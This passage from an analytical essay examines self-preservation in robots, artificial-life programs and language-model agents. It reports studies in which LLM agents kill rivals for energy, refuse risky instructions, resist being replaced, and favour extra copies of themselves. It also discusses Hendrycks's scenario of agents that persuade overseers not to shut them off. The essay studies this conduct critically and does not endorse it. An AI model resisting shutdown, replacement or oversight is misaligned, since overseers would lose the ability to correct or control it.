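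SlugBot never completed this cycle or did any useful work on energy from slugs. Kelly reports in *SlugBot* that the prototype could detect plastic slugs and ignore stones in the laboratory, but its gripper could not reach into deep dips in the ground. The Engineer's *The rise of the energy autonomous robot* concludes that the machine could find and capture slugs well enough, but that its energy system would never have produced enough power to run it.

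EcoBot-II, which Melhuish and colleagues described in 2006, carried eight microbial fuel cells containing bacteria from sewage sludge. As the bacteria broke down food, they released electrons, which flowed through a circuit as a current. The current was too weak to run the motors continuously, so the robot stored energy until it had enough to move a centimetre or two towards a light, measure the temperature and send the reading by radio.

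For the long runs, the team put one dead fly in each of the robot's eight fuel cells. On average, the robot ran for 11 days and covered 2 metres. The flies contained about 701 joules, of which the robot got 9.5 joules (1.35 per cent) as useful electrical energy, about enough to lift one kilogram by a metre. Over 11 days, that averages 10 millionths of a watt. Melhuish and colleagues say that the robot moved about every 14 minutes, but they also list 150 moves in 264 hours, or one every 106 minutes, so the shorter interval can't have lasted for the whole run.

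EcoBot-II also relied on people to supply the flies, moisten the electrodes and replace lost water. It could not catch food or get rid of waste. It converted fuel into work but did not have to find the fuel, so it did not complete McFarland and Spier's basic cycle. Its successor, EcoBot-III, collected food and water and expelled its waste, which Scientific American explains would otherwise have poisoned the bacteria. It ran without help for up to seven days but used only about 1 per cent of the energy in its food.

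In the EcoBots, running out was real, but an empty fuel cell was not necessarily dead. Melhuish and colleagues deliberately exhausted the cells before each run, then fed them, and the current rose again. If the bacteria themselves died, however, more food would not bring them back. The robot would need a new culture, which it had no means of obtaining, although people could take one from a sewage works. EcoBot could thus lose something that it could not restore by itself, even though its electronics would still work. (Whether a battery or even living bacteria would give the robot a real stake is a question for a later section.)

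Melhuish and colleagues expected that future robots would have to protect their bacteria, for example by moving into the shade on a hot day to keep the temperature within safe limits. EcoBot-II had no such behaviour, and its designers had built in its attraction to light. *Grounding motivation in energy autonomy* combined an evolved controller with a microbial fuel cell, but both the robot and the fuel cell were simulated, so no living bacteria were involved.

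## Language-model agents placed in a world with energy and death

The Khepera robot's recharging behavior evolved over 240 generations of selection. Language-model agents don't evolve this way. Developers train the models on text and then to be useful, and an experimenter places them in a world where running out of energy means death. If these agents protect themselves from the start, selection in that world can't be the reason. (A later section covers whether AI development itself selects for self-preservation.)

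### The Sugarscape experiment

Masumori and Ikegami (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, tested eight models of the time in a world based on Sugarscape, a 1990s simulation of simple agents that compete for resources on a grid. Their grid measured 30 by 30 cells. At each step, an agent received a text description of its surroundings and its energy level, and chose what to do under these rules:

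- Moving costs 2 units of energy, and staying put or sending a message costs 1.
- Stepping onto an energy source adds 50 units.
- Reproducing costs 150 units.
- An agent can give energy to a nearby agent, or kill it and take its energy.
- An agent that runs out of energy dies and disappears from the grid.

The instructions set no goal, but their wording wasn't neutral. According to them, agents could "attack and kill" others and would "die" without energy. Each step's prompt also included the agent's age in "steps survived" and a request for its "thoughts and feelings".

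When energy was plentiful, GPT-4o-mini agents reproduced without being told to, and their numbers grew exponentially. Masumori and Ikegami suggest that the agents have an intrinsic drive to reproduce. However, the prompt listed reproduction as a possible action, so an agent could have tried it without such a drive. The population could hardly have evolved, since every agent ran the same model with the same basic instructions.

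In one test of behaviour under scarcity, two agents started side by side with 20 units of energy each and no energy sources anywhere. Killing the other agent would gain at most 20 units, enough for ten more moves. One attacker announced, "Apologies, but I need energy to survive. Initiating attack."

In another test, an agent had instructions to go north and collect treasure within 20 steps. The route was safe in one version, but in the other the agent had to cross a poison zone, and its instructions included a warning that it would "die soon" if it stepped there. The table gives the percentage of trials in which agents attacked, shared energy or obeyed.

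| Model | Attacked | Attacked when told it was a game | Shared energy | Obeyed, safe route | Obeyed, poison route |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 83 | 17 | 0 | 100 | 33 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0 | 0 | 0 | 50 | 33 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 33 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0 | 0 | 17 | 100 | 100 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0 | 0 | 83 | 100 | 33 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50 | 50 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
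| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 83 |

The results vary widely and don't support the paper's conclusion that larger models are more aggressive, since GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 never attacked in this test. Obedience fell from 100 to 33 per cent in three of the eight models, while three others always obeyed. Gemini 2.5 Pro killed its neighbour for energy half the time, but always went into the poison when told to fetch the treasure.

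The samples were also very small. The paper doesn't give the number of trials, but the percentages and standard deviations in the scarcity test are consistent with six for each model and prompt. If so, GPT-4o attacked in five of six trials normally and in one of six when told it was a player in a simulation game. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 8 per cent of the time. The drop in obedience from six of six trials to two of six is about as uncertain for any one model, but it is more convincing because three models showed it.

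The models that always obeyed probably died on the way to the treasure, since they advanced about 6.7 steps on average on the poison route, compared with 13 or 14 on the safe one. An agent apparently counted as having obeyed even if it didn't get the treasure.

### Later worlds and newer models

Experiments in 2026 also found large differences between models. In Emergence AI's *EMERGENCE WORLD*, agents lived in simulated towns for up to 15 days and had to take certain actions to gain energy. They could die by running out of energy or by a vote of the town council (Euronews, 2026). According to Huxiu's *AI社会实验* (2026), all ten agents running Claude Sonnet 4.6 survived without committing a crime, while all ten running Gemini 3 Flash survived but committed 683. The Grok 4.1 Fast agents committed 183 crimes and were all dead within four days.

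The GPT-5-mini agents committed only two crimes, but all died within seven days because, as Fortune (2026) puts it, they "forgot to prioritize their own survival". In a town with mixed models, an agent called Mira cast the deciding vote for its own removal. Emergence AI ran each town several times and found the same broad patterns, though the published figures come from one run of each town.

Hansen, Tonini and colleagues (2026), in *The Energy Society*, made thinking itself use up energy. Five small models could earn energy by answering exam questions, but paid for every token (a word or part of a word) they generated. The cost of a response was

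*C* = 0.015 × *T* × √*S*

where *T* is the number of tokens and *S* is the model's size in billions of parameters. A response of 1,000 tokens therefore cost a model of size 4 about 30 units and one of size 9 about 45. An agent with no energy became inactive, but another agent could revive it with a donation.

The instructions made staying active the agents' primary motivation and told them to maximise either their own energy or the group's total. In the standard setting, with five runs of 30 rounds for each goal, agents told to maximise their own energy never donated, and the three smallest models stayed active throughout. With the group goal, one of those three, Gemma4-E4B, used 29 per cent of its actions to donate and became inactive in two of the five runs. Most donations went to the two larger models, which used energy fastest. In a version that let agents sabotage jobs for little energy,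 they did so only four times, always under the individual goal.

Hansen and colleagues interpret the donations as a willingness to risk deactivation for the group, but the agents may instead have misjudged how much they could spare. Either way, changing the stated goal affected how well the agents protected themselves.

### What could explain the behaviour

Masumori and Ikegami suggest that models learn to value survival from human writing. People who write about food, danger and rivals usually take for granted that staying alive matters, so a model that learns to predict such writing also learns how people try to survive. In *TerraLingua* (2026), a grid world where agents can starve, steal energy and reproduce, one agent said, "I am reproducing to continue my legacy." The world's energy rules don't include legacy, so the idea most likely came from human writing.

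Training on suitable text can produce self-preserving behaviour. In *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026), researchers trained a model on answers that treated its continued operation as worth preserving. It then argued for its own continuation in scenarios outside the training data, most strongly when the answers had given first-person reasons. This doesn't establish that ordinary text has the same effect. Imitation doesn't explain why Claude 3.5 Haiku usually shared its energy when GPT-4o usually killed, since both presumably learned from similar writing. Differences in later training are a likely cause.

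The agents that attacked had no assigned task, so the argument that a dead agent can't complete its task doesn't explain the attacks. It doesn't explain the refusals very well either. The treasure hunt lasted only 20 steps, and the instructions included no later task. An agent that cared only about the treasure should have taken the risk, because refusing meant certain failure.

*Detecting Intrinsic and Instrumental Self-Preservation in Autonomous Agents* (2026) defines the two possible aims mathematically. An agent that values survival for its own sake maximises the expected value of Σ γ^*t* × alive(*t*), where alive(*t*) is 1 if the agent is still running at time *t* and 0 otherwise. An agent that values survival only as a means maximises the expected value of Σ γ^*t* × *r*(*t*), where *r*(*t*) is its reward at time *t*. In both, γ is a number below 1 that gives later times less weight.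 The two agents often behave alike, because an agent usually has to be running to earn rewards. But if the only remaining reward is likely to kill the agent, the first would avoid it and the second would pursue it. By this test, the models that always entered the poison behaved like the second kind, though they may just have been following instructions.

Training that rewards finished tasks should also push an agent towards the treasure, so it explains obedience better than refusal. It could still teach caution if agents that died early usually scored nothing. In experiments, models have sometimes resisted being switched off. Chin (2026), in *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation*, attributes this to goal pursuit rather than a survival instinct. Uuk and colleagues consider role-playing and instruction-following possible explanations too.

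An established drive to survive should appear in many different situations and be hard to remove by changing the wording. Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini and colleagues (2026) provide perhaps the best evidence for such a drive in *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models*. They asked 23 models whether to replace an AI system with one that scored better on average. Each model considered the same 1,000 cases twice, once as the system in use and once as the proposed replacement. The researchers counted how often a model recommended keeping the old system when in the first role but replacing it when in the second.

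Thirteen models did this in more than 40 per cent of cases. The rate was 61 per cent for GPT-5.2 and 3.5 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.5. In one Qwen model, an instruction to accept replacement reduced the rate from 77 to 32 per cent. A variant of that model trained to reason at length had a rate of 33 per cent without the instruction.

Migliarini and colleagues also had models judge the cases as outsiders. The outsiders generally agreed with the models in the replacement role, which suggested that the bias came mainly from the threatened system. But the replacement always had the better average score, so a model that argued for its assigned side would produce much the same result. The researchers could test this by having a model argue for the old system as its salesperson, with no threat to itself.

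*Survive at All Costs* (2026) looked for signs of a drive inside models and linked risky behaviour under threats such as dismissal to a "persona vector", a pattern of internal activity associated with self-preservation. This is evidence that the models represent something about self-preservation, but the same pattern might appear when a model plays a character who wants to live.

### The objection that the model is continuing a story

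A language model's basic training teaches it to continue text. Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023) argue in *Role-Play with Large Language Models* that if the text so far describes a character under threat, a likely continuation is that the character tries to survive. The training data contains many such characters, including AI systems in science fiction that attack people to protect themselves. On this view, the Sugarscape prompt sets up a survival story and GPT-4o continues it.

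If models are continuing a survival story, their behavior should change when the prompt no longer sounds like one, whereas a general habit of surviving that they had absorbed should persist. In *How Large Language Models are Designed to Hallucinate* (2025), researchers told twelve models that they were about to be shut down. Adding an invented history of reasoning before the announcement increased self-preserving language in ten of them. A reminder that the model had no self or goals reduced it in most. These results fit the story-continuation explanation, but the test was small, and the reminder was more or less an instruction on how to respond.

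GPT-4o's response to the word "game" is hard to interpret for a similar reason. Masumori and Ikegami suggest that the drop in attacks may mean the model's usual aggression reflects a genuine survival instinct. A person who feared death would stop worrying on learning that it was only a game. But the drop could also mean that "game" suggested a friendlier story.

Better controls could separate the explanations:

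- **Neutral wording.** The prompt could call energy "counter A" and say that an agent's turns end when the counter reaches zero. Masumori and Ikegami tried milder words for "kill" and found similar behaviour, but the prompt still said that agents could die.
- **Unfamiliar settings.** The same costs and choices could appear in an invented accounting exercise, with no creatures, food or rivals. A general habit or drive should carry over if the model understands that its own operation is at risk.
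- **Penalties other than death.** The poison could send the agent back to the start with too little time to try again, or cancel its remaining turns. If agents refused equally often when the practical loss was the same, death would have no special role.

A further version could threaten a different agent that the model controls. If the model protected that agent just as carefully, it would be hard to attribute the behaviour to concern for itself.

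Even if the objection is right, an agent with access to email or a bank account can cause real damage while playing a role, as Shanahan and colleagues point out. They also ask what such an agent would try to preserve, since it might identify with its hardware, all running copies of the model, one conversation, or a saved state that someone could restart. In Sugarscape, death removes a character from the grid but leaves the model intact.

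The simplest explanation of the 2025 results seems to be that the models were continuing a story and had been trained differently. An explanation based on a general survival drive would have to account for why Gemini 2.5 Pro killed for energy but walked into poison. The case against a drive is weaker for newer models, because the controls that could rule one out are still missing.

### How this differs from selected self-preservation

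In Avida, playing dead spread because organisms that did it escaped deletion. GPT-4o agents killed their neighbours even though killing had not made any earlier GPT-4o agents more common. When the GPT-5-mini agents starved, their deaths did not change the model, so a new run would start with agents just as likely to neglect their energy. In Tierra, programs that failed like this would have left no descendants.

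Language-model agents can also respond to a threat that neither they nor any ancestor has met, if the prompt describes it. If an experimenter made attacks fatal to the attacker and told the agents, they could stop attacking immediately, whereas an Avida population would first need new variants to arise and spread. But because language-model agents rely on the description, they may also defend themselves against a threat that exists only in the prompt, or miss a real one that the prompt leaves out.

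The two sources of self-preservation could combine. In TerraLingua, offspring inherit their parent's personality traits with small changes, so traits that help agents survive and reproduce could become more common, even though the underlying model stays the same. An experimenter could measure what selection added by putting agents with traits from early and late in a run into the same new world and comparing how long they last.

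## What selection for persistence protects: the code or the individual

When a TerraLingua agent starves, its personality traits may persist in its offspring, and the language model that produced its words stays the same. Whether anything has survived depends on whether we count the agent, its traits or the model. Biologists face a similar question about animals, which die while copies of their genes persist.

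### Replicators and vehicles

The evolutionary biologist Richard Dawkins distinguished the code from the individual in *The Selfish Gene* (1976) and refined the distinction in 1982. A replicator is anything that gets copied, such as a gene. A vehicle is the individual that carries replicators and meets the environment. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Units and Levels of Selection*, each deer is a vehicle and the genes that tend to make it swifter are replicators. In 1980 the philosopher David Hull proposed the term "interactor," which, unlike "vehicle," doesn't suggest a passive container. An interactor is anything that deals with its environment as a whole and thereby affects which replicators get copied.

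Dawkins gave priority to replicators, writing in *Replicators and Vehicles* (1982) that "all adaptations are for the preservation of DNA". In Edge's *A Survival Machine*, he compares an animal to a robot that carries its own blueprint. If something eats the animal, the blueprint is destroyed too, so the genes that last are those whose animals live long enough to reproduce. In this argument, an animal's survival has a limited role, and a program's survival may have an even smaller one, because a program's blueprint often exists elsewhere too.

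Godfrey-Smith warns in *The Replicator in Retrospect* (2000) that talk of who "ultimately benefits" from an adaptation is only metaphor. There are facts about which things lasted longer or became more numerous because of a trait, but no further fact about whom the trait was for. Asking whether selection protects the code or the individual therefore means asking whether it favours traits that make individuals last or traits that make copies of their code more common.

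### How much a longer life is worth

The Euler-Lotka equation puts long life and fast copying on the same scale. Orive (2018) gives a version for populations that change in steps:

Σ *l*(*x*) × *m*(*x*) / λ^*x* = 1

Here *x* is an individual's age in steps, *l*(*x*) is its chance of reaching that age, *m*(*x*) is the number of copies it makes at that age, and λ is the factor by which its line eventually grows per step. We divide the number of copies an individual can expect to make at each age by how much the line has grown by that age, and the correct λ makes the results add up to 1. Late copies count for less in a growing line, because by then the early copies have made copies of their own.

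Suppose one program never dies and copies itself every two steps. Its chance of reaching any age is 1, so the equation becomes 1/λ² + 1/λ⁴ + 1/λ⁶ + … = 1. The series sums to 1/(λ² − 1), so λ² is 2 and λ is about 1.41. Another program makes two copies after one step and then dies. Its equation is 2/λ = 1, so λ is 2. After ten steps, the immortal program's line has 32 members and the short-lived program's line has 1,024.

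The immortal program would have to copy itself every step to keep up with the short-lived program. It would then leave itself and one copy, while the short-lived program leaves two copies. Surviving another step therefore contributes exactly as much as making one working copy, and selection favours survival only if it reduces the number of working copies made by less than one.

Survival becomes more valuable when copies often fail. If a third of them work, the short-lived line shrinks by a third every step, while the immortal line grows by about 15 per cent. The two lines grow equally fast when about 64 per cent of copies work.

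These calculations assume that there is always room for another copy. Suppose instead that a memory has 1,000 places, all full, and that a copy can only go into a place left by a dead program. Ten of the programs are immortal and 990 are short-lived. At each step the short-lived programs die, and new copies compete at random for the empty places. Copies that find no place disappear. In the first step, 1,980 copies of the short-lived programs and about five copies of the immortal ones compete for 990 places. The immortal programs gain only two or three places in that step, but they never lose any. On average, they make up more than half of the population after about 19 steps and nearly all of it after 25.

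Tierra and Avida didn't work like this. Both killed old programs to make room for new ones, and an individual could do little or nothing to prevent it, which helps explain why both favoured faster copying. To predict whether a digital population will evolve long-lived individuals, we need to know how new programs get space as well as how often individuals die.

### Bodies that outlast their code

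In Tierra, the individual is a running program with a processor and a place in the reaper's queue, and the replicator is its sequence of instructions. After a hyper-parasite captures a parasite, the parasite may survive for a while as an individual, but it no longer helps its own code spread, and parasite lines captured this way die out.

An ordinary parasite's code can spread even though the parasite cannot copy itself. Godfrey-Smith makes the same point about viruses, arguing that wherever there is machinery for reproduction, something can exploit it and skip the processes reproduction usually requires. But a parasite's code lasts only while it has hosts, and Tierra's parasites made their own hosts scarce. Selection favoured the parasites whose code was copied fastest at the time, without protecting the future of their line.

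A trait can also spread by helping relatives, since they carry much of the same code. In a review of Dawkins, the biologist John Maynard Smith gives the example of helping a sister raise a child she would not otherwise have raised. This counts as half a child towards a person's inclusive fitness, a measure that includes help to relatives. Identical programs share all their code, so a program that made one fewer copy of itself so that its twin could make two more would help that code spread. The copies of MICE that shut themselves down in Core War are a similar case, although a person designed them to do so.

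Ray attributed the social programs in Tierra to the close relatedness that remained after hyper-parasites had taken over. But these programs sacrificed nothing for one another. Each could copy itself only if it had a similar neighbour, and relatedness made such neighbours common. They are therefore weaker evidence for selection through relatives than a program that gave up its own copies to help relatives would be.

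The Avida organisms that played dead in Ofria's test lost very little by doing so, because copies made in the test environment could not join the population. Such copies were what Dawkins called dead-end replicators, which have no prospect of a long line of descendants. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Units and Levels of Selection* gives the DNA in a chicken's wing as an example, unlike the DNA in its egg. The mutant outside the test was more like the DNA in the egg. If it was the only organism with a new mutation, deleting it would also have deleted the new code. Once it had passed the test and made copies, any one of them could be deleted without losing that code.

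In the robot experiments, the robots' bodies outlasted the code that controlled them. A single Khepera body ran every network in turn, and mEDEA's robots regularly replaced their genomes with ones from other robots. If a robot's charge carries over to the next genome, selection does not favor genomes that leave the battery full, unless the next genome is likely to be a close relative.

### Selection among things that do not reproduce

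All these cases involve copying, but some philosophers and biologists argue that selection can act without it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Replication and Reproduction* (2001) notes that even Dawkins called the survival of the fittest a special case of the survival of the stable. Suppose a population has 1,000 fragile objects and 1,000 durable ones, and each step destroys half of the fragile ones and a tenth of the durable ones. After ten steps, about one fragile object and 349 durable ones remain. Durable objects now make up more than 99 per cent of the population, up from half, but the population is shrinking toward zero and no new kind has appeared.

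A population can maintain its size if its members produce new ones, even if they don't pass on their traits. Suppose half of the new members are durable, regardless of which members produced them, and durable members last twice as long as fragile ones. There will eventually be about twice as many durable members as fragile ones, and the advantage will then stop growing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also describes simulations by the philosopher Pierrick Bourrat that began without any inheritance. When small mutations could make offspring slightly more or less like their parents, the populations evolved towards accurate copying. Replicators may therefore be a product of selection rather than a requirement for it to start.

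Papale, Kulish and colleagues (2026), in *A niche construction-based approach to evolution by natural selection without reproduction*, simulated another way for success to accumulate. Niche construction means changing the environment in a way that affects the later success of one's own kind, as beavers do by building dams. In the model, the environment produces two types of unit, A and B, at random. The units do not reproduce, but each unit of a niche-constructing type makes the environment more likely to produce that type in future. The simulation wipes out every unit at regular intervals, so only the changes to the environment carry over.

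The team first had the environment produce B at twice A's starting rate, but only A could change the environment. With unlimited resources, A made up 83 per cent of the population after two extinctions. When B could also change the environment, but half as effectively, A still came to dominate, though this took more than a dozen extinctions when resources were limited.

They then gave both types the same starting rate but made B last 20 steps and A only 10, with an extinction every 50 steps. Without niche construction, B was more common. When only A could change the environment, A quickly took over. When both could change it and A was twice as effective, the two types ended up about equally common. When the team doubled A's effect, A took over again.

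In the final experiment, the team connected 100 small environments in a grid. Only one of them produced A at the start. B lasted twice as long as A but could not change its surroundings. At each extinction, every unit had a 1 per cent chance of moving to a neighbouring environment instead of disappearing. A was the more common type across the grid after 20 extinctions and had nearly replaced B after 35.

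The type whose members lasted half as long could win even though nothing reproduced. Success depended on how much a unit did to bring about more units of its type. The model shows only that proportions can change in this way. It has two types and no mutation, so nothing new can evolve. The team left for later work the question of what happens if the changes to the environment wear off.

It is also unclear whether the model really works without copying, because the environment keeps a record of which units have been there. Godfrey-Smith defines one thing as a replicate of another if the two are similar and the earlier one helped produce the later one in a way that is responsible for the similarity. An A has some influence on later A's, but it shares that influence with many other units, so this is at best a marginal case of replication.

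### What would persist in a language model

The main things that could persist with a language model are the weights, a running instance (one process with its current conversation), a prompt and a product line. *Evolvable AI*, by Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, also includes learning rules and the conditions under which people deploy a system among the things that could evolve.

Rainey (2026), in *Autogenic transitions in individuality*, describes how current language models last as "persistence without descent". Developers retrain and update them, and improvements carry over to the next version, but the models have no offspring of their own. Rainey contrasts them with possible AI lineages that would copy themselves and vary, so that natural selection could act on them in the usual way. Selection could also act on organisations. If AI systems stored a company's routines and people could copy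 those systems into new companies, competition might favour the combinations of business and AI that spread most reliably.

Persistence without descent describes a product line well, because the line continues by replacing its members. Model weights are more like a genome, because people can copy the file exactly and run it on many machines. A running instance leaves nothing behind unless something saves its context, so selection among instances cannot accumulate anything.

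A prompt can spread between AI agents without changing their weights. In *Memes*, Dawkins quotes the psychologist Nicholas Humphrey's remark that an idea can turn a brain into a vehicle for spreading it, much as a virus uses a cell. An instruction that made agents pass it on to other agents would use their models in the same way. The instruction could persist even if every agent stopped running right after passing it on, and it might spread to another company's models.

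The behaviour that would count as self-preserving is different in each case:

| What persists | What would end it | What would not end it | Behaviour that would preserve it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Deletion of every copy | The end of a conversation | Getting the file kept or copied |
| Running instance | The end of the process | Deletion of other instances | Delaying its own shutdown |
| Prompt | People and agents no longer using it | A switch to another model | Getting repeated or stored |
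| Product line | The lack of a successor | The retirement of one version | Helping to bring about a successor |

A test for whether a system protects itself as an individual can therefore miss behavior that protects its line. Migliarini and colleagues looked for models that resisted replacement, but if the replacement were the next version in the same line, accepting it could keep the line going.

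Hao and Ho (2026), in *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models*, tested how much it matters what a model identifies with, though they used training instead of selection. They trained different versions of five open models to identify with their weights, running instance, model family, goal or preferences. Each version learned from 1,200 short dialogues about what the model was and what would end it. The dialogues contained no wishes or recommended actions. The versions then chose between options in invented scenarios.

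Versions that identified with their weights were 45 percentage points more likely than the original models to reject a plan to replace the weights and delete every copy. Versions that identified with their running instance were 52 points more likely to reject ending it. When the plan would end something a version did not identify with, the rejection rate was lower than the original model's in 14 of 20 comparisons.

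In other scenarios, the model could agree to be shut down and have its local weights deleted while another system took over its work. The versions that identified with their weights agreed in 74 per cent of responses when that system was an identical copy, but in only 18 per cent when it was unrelated. The versions that identified with their running instance agreed in only 11 and 5 per cent, respectively. The original models agreed in 47 per cent for an identical copy and 58 per cent for an unrelated system.

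Identifying with something that can exist in several places also made the models more willing to multiply. The original models approved an unnecessary copy of themselves 15 per cent of the time, while versions that identified with their weights, family, goal or preferences did so 42 to 53 per cent of the time. When asked to configure a successor, those that identified with their family, goal or preferences chose to make it their continuation in 43 to 48 per cent of responses, compared with 4 per cent for the original models. Testing only for resistance to shutdown could miss this kind of self-preservation, because a model might accept its own shutdown and still favour more copies of itself.

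The models answered multiple-choice questions and did not act on their answers. Their training had also told them what would end them, so they may have been applying a definition when they refused. The results are good evidence that a model's description of itself can change which losses it says it would resist, but they don't show what selection would preserve. A system can identify with something other than what selection favours. People, for example, usually care more about their own lives than about spreading their genes. Similarly, a model might try to prolong each conversation even though developers were choosing between sets of weights. Selection would work against that habit only if it made the weights less likely to be kept or copied.

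### When the program is its own blueprint

A deer is easy to distinguish from its genes, but in Tierra the same instructions store an organism's inherited information and carry out its activities. Ray compared this to the RNA world, a proposed early stage of life in which RNA did both jobs. One could object that it makes no sense to ask whether selection protects the code or the individual when the copied text is also what runs.

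Hull replied that replicator and interactor are roles, and one thing can fill both. Hull and Godfrey-Smith accept that a whole asexual organism can be a replicator. Dawkins counted only its genome, partly because an organism generally can't pass on changes to its body. Whether changes can be passed on is also a useful test for programs. If a bit flips in a Tierran program's instructions, its later copies can inherit the change, but they don't inherit the numbers in its processor or its place in the reaper's queue. The instructions are therefore the replicator, even though they also run, and the processor and queue position belong only to the individual.

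The random-code soup of Agüera y Arcas and colleagues is a harder case because its strings have no processors or queue positions of their own. We can still compare a trait that helps a string avoid being overwritten with one that helps its pattern spread.

Another reply, from Godfrey-Smith, is that natural selection doesn't strictly need replicators, because Lewontin's principles require only that offspring resemble their parents more than they resemble other members of the population. If larger individuals have more offspring and size is partly heritable, the average size can increase even if no offspring is an exact copy. But this makes it less clear what has persisted, since that depends on how much resemblance we require.

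That problem is more serious for language models than the overlap between code and machine, because a file of weights is easy to distinguish from the process that runs it. Further training can change many of the weights slightly while the model behaves almost as before. Under Hao and Ho's definitions, the result is a different individual if the model is identified with its weights, but the same one if it is identified with its family. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the same difficulty for replicators in general, since two things can count as copies under a coarse description but not under a finer one, and there is no agreed rule for choosing between the descriptions. Agents that save notes for later instances make the problem harder, because the next instance can inherit what an earlier one learned while running.

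## Whether AI development already selects for self-preservation

Developers train many versions of a model, keep some, and build later versions on the ones they keep. Users then keep using some products and drop others. This is a kind of selection, and philosophers, biologists and AI researchers disagree about whether it favours systems that protect themselves.

Selection in AI development takes place more between models than within them. During a training run, an algorithm repeatedly adjusts one model's weights to reduce its errors, and nothing reproduces or dies. *Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) therefore treats a training run as development, like the growth of one organism. On this view, the evolving population consists of trained models, which people copy, modify, deploy or abandon.

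### Hendrycks's argument from competition

Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety made the best-known case for concern in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*. He argues that natural selection may become a dominant force in AI development and that it tends to produce selfish behaviour. If both are true, the most influential AI agents will probably be selfish, even if some developers build agents that aren't.

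Hendrycks calls behaviour selfish if it spreads a system's own information, often at others' expense, whether or not the system intends this. The lancet liver fluke, a parasite, is selfish in this sense when it makes an infected ant climb a blade of grass, where a grazing animal will eat it. An AI that takes over someone's job is often selfish in this sense too. The definition also covers a printing press that puts scribes out of work, so a system can be selfish without having a goal of self-preservation.

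Lewontin's conditions are easy to meet on this account. Developers reuse designs and training data, and models can imitate earlier models, so the conditions can hold even if new models aren't copies of old ones. Generations could also become very short if AI systems begin to design their successors.

In Hendrycks's hypothetical story, competition between companies leads to AI agents that preserve themselves. An agent given the rule "don't get caught breaking the law" has more options than one given the rule "never break the law", so it will sometimes do better, and companies that use it will gain on their competitors. As agents prove reliable, companies check them less. Agents that persuade their overseers not to switch them off, or that become part of a power grid or a financial system, are harder to remove and so tend to remain. The story combines selection with Omohundro's reasoning, since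 many of these agents protect themselves to finish their work.

Hendrycks uses web browsers to illustrate evolution outside biology. Internet Explorer stayed in use partly because Microsoft stopped users from removing it and some websites required it. Nothing in the browser's code resisted deletion, and Microsoft benefited from its continued use. An AI product could last in the same way while the model inside it did nothing to protect itself.

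### Darwinian spaces

In *The Selfish Machine?*, the philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich reply that Lewontin's conditions are only a minimum. They use Godfrey-Smith's framework of Darwinian spaces, in which a population can be more or less Darwinian along several scales. These include how accurately traits pass to offspring, whether small changes in design lead to small changes in success, and how much success depends on an individual's own features. Empires are a marginal case because they grow at one another's expense but do not clearly reproduce. Most computer viruses are marginal too, since their copies do not vary.

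AI development differs from the standard biological case. Companies borrow ideas from rivals, so features pass between lineages as well as down them. A new version may be a complete redesign. Most importantly for Boudry and Friederich, engineers partly understand what a change will do before they make it. The borrowing matters particularly for self-preservation, because a company can copy a useful technique from an old model and then retire the model, so the technique can spread without the model lasting.

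Boudry and Friederich compare AI development to domestication. When breeders want tame animals, even fierce competition to be chosen produces tame animals, and AI companies have commercial reasons to want obedient products.

An equation that Hendrycks cites because it contains no biology helps to locate the disagreement. The Price equation splits the change in the average of a trait, from one generation to the next, into two parts:

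Δ*z̄* = Cov(*w*, *z*) / *w̄* + E(*w* × Δ*z*) / *w̄*

Here *z* is how much of the trait a system has, *w* is the number of successors it leaves, *w̄* is the average of *w*, and Δ*z* is the average difference in *z* between a system's successors and the system itself. The first part is selection, which is positive when systems with more of the trait leave more successors. The second part covers whatever changes between a system and its successors.

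Suppose that half of 100 models resist being switched off. They leave an average of 1.2 successors each, perhaps because they are better at finishing tasks, and the others leave 1. The first part of the equation is 0.05 / 1.1, so selection alone would raise the share of resistant models from 50 to about 54.5 per cent. But if developers also train the resistance out of a fifth of those models' successors, the second part is −0.12 / 1.1, and the share falls to about 43.6 per cent. Competition would favour resistance in this example, as Hendrycks fears, but developers would still be making it less common. Lewontin's conditions don't determine how large either part is, or whether selection favours the trait.

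Boudry and Friederich accept a conditional version of Hendrycks's conclusion. If superintelligent systems "went feral" and reproduced without human supervision, selection could favour those that resisted reprogramming and shutdown, which could be very dangerous.

### Breeding for milk and breeding for intelligence

In April 2026 the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels, who had earlier worked on the Brussels robots, made a similar distinction in *Evolvable AI*. In a "breeder" scenario, people set the selection criteria and control reproduction, while in an "ecosystem" scenario, selection arises from an open environment without such control.

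They still find the comparison with farm animals too reassuring. Breeding cows for more milk doesn't affect a farmer's ability to decide which cows breed. But developers select AI systems for cognitive ability, and in this view people can control other species because they have more of it. Each successful round of breeding narrows that gap. *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, a release from Szathmáry's institute, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, adds that an AI system could be dangerous long before it matched human intelligence, since even the rabies virus manipulates its hosts. The rabies example also suggests that superior intelligence isn't enough to guarantee control, because people can't control the virus's reproduction as they do that of cows.

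In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, Boudry answers that people have selected chess computers for ability for decades without finding them harder to control. Boudry thinks a desire for self-preservation has to come from a programmer or from thousands of generations of blind selection. The chess example is good evidence that ability doesn't automatically bring such a desire. It is weaker evidence about control, because a chess program can only choose moves on a board, whereas a general agent could use skill at programming and persuasion to get around its overseers if it had a reason to. Omohundro's argument provides a possible reason that requires neither a programmer's intention nor blind selection.

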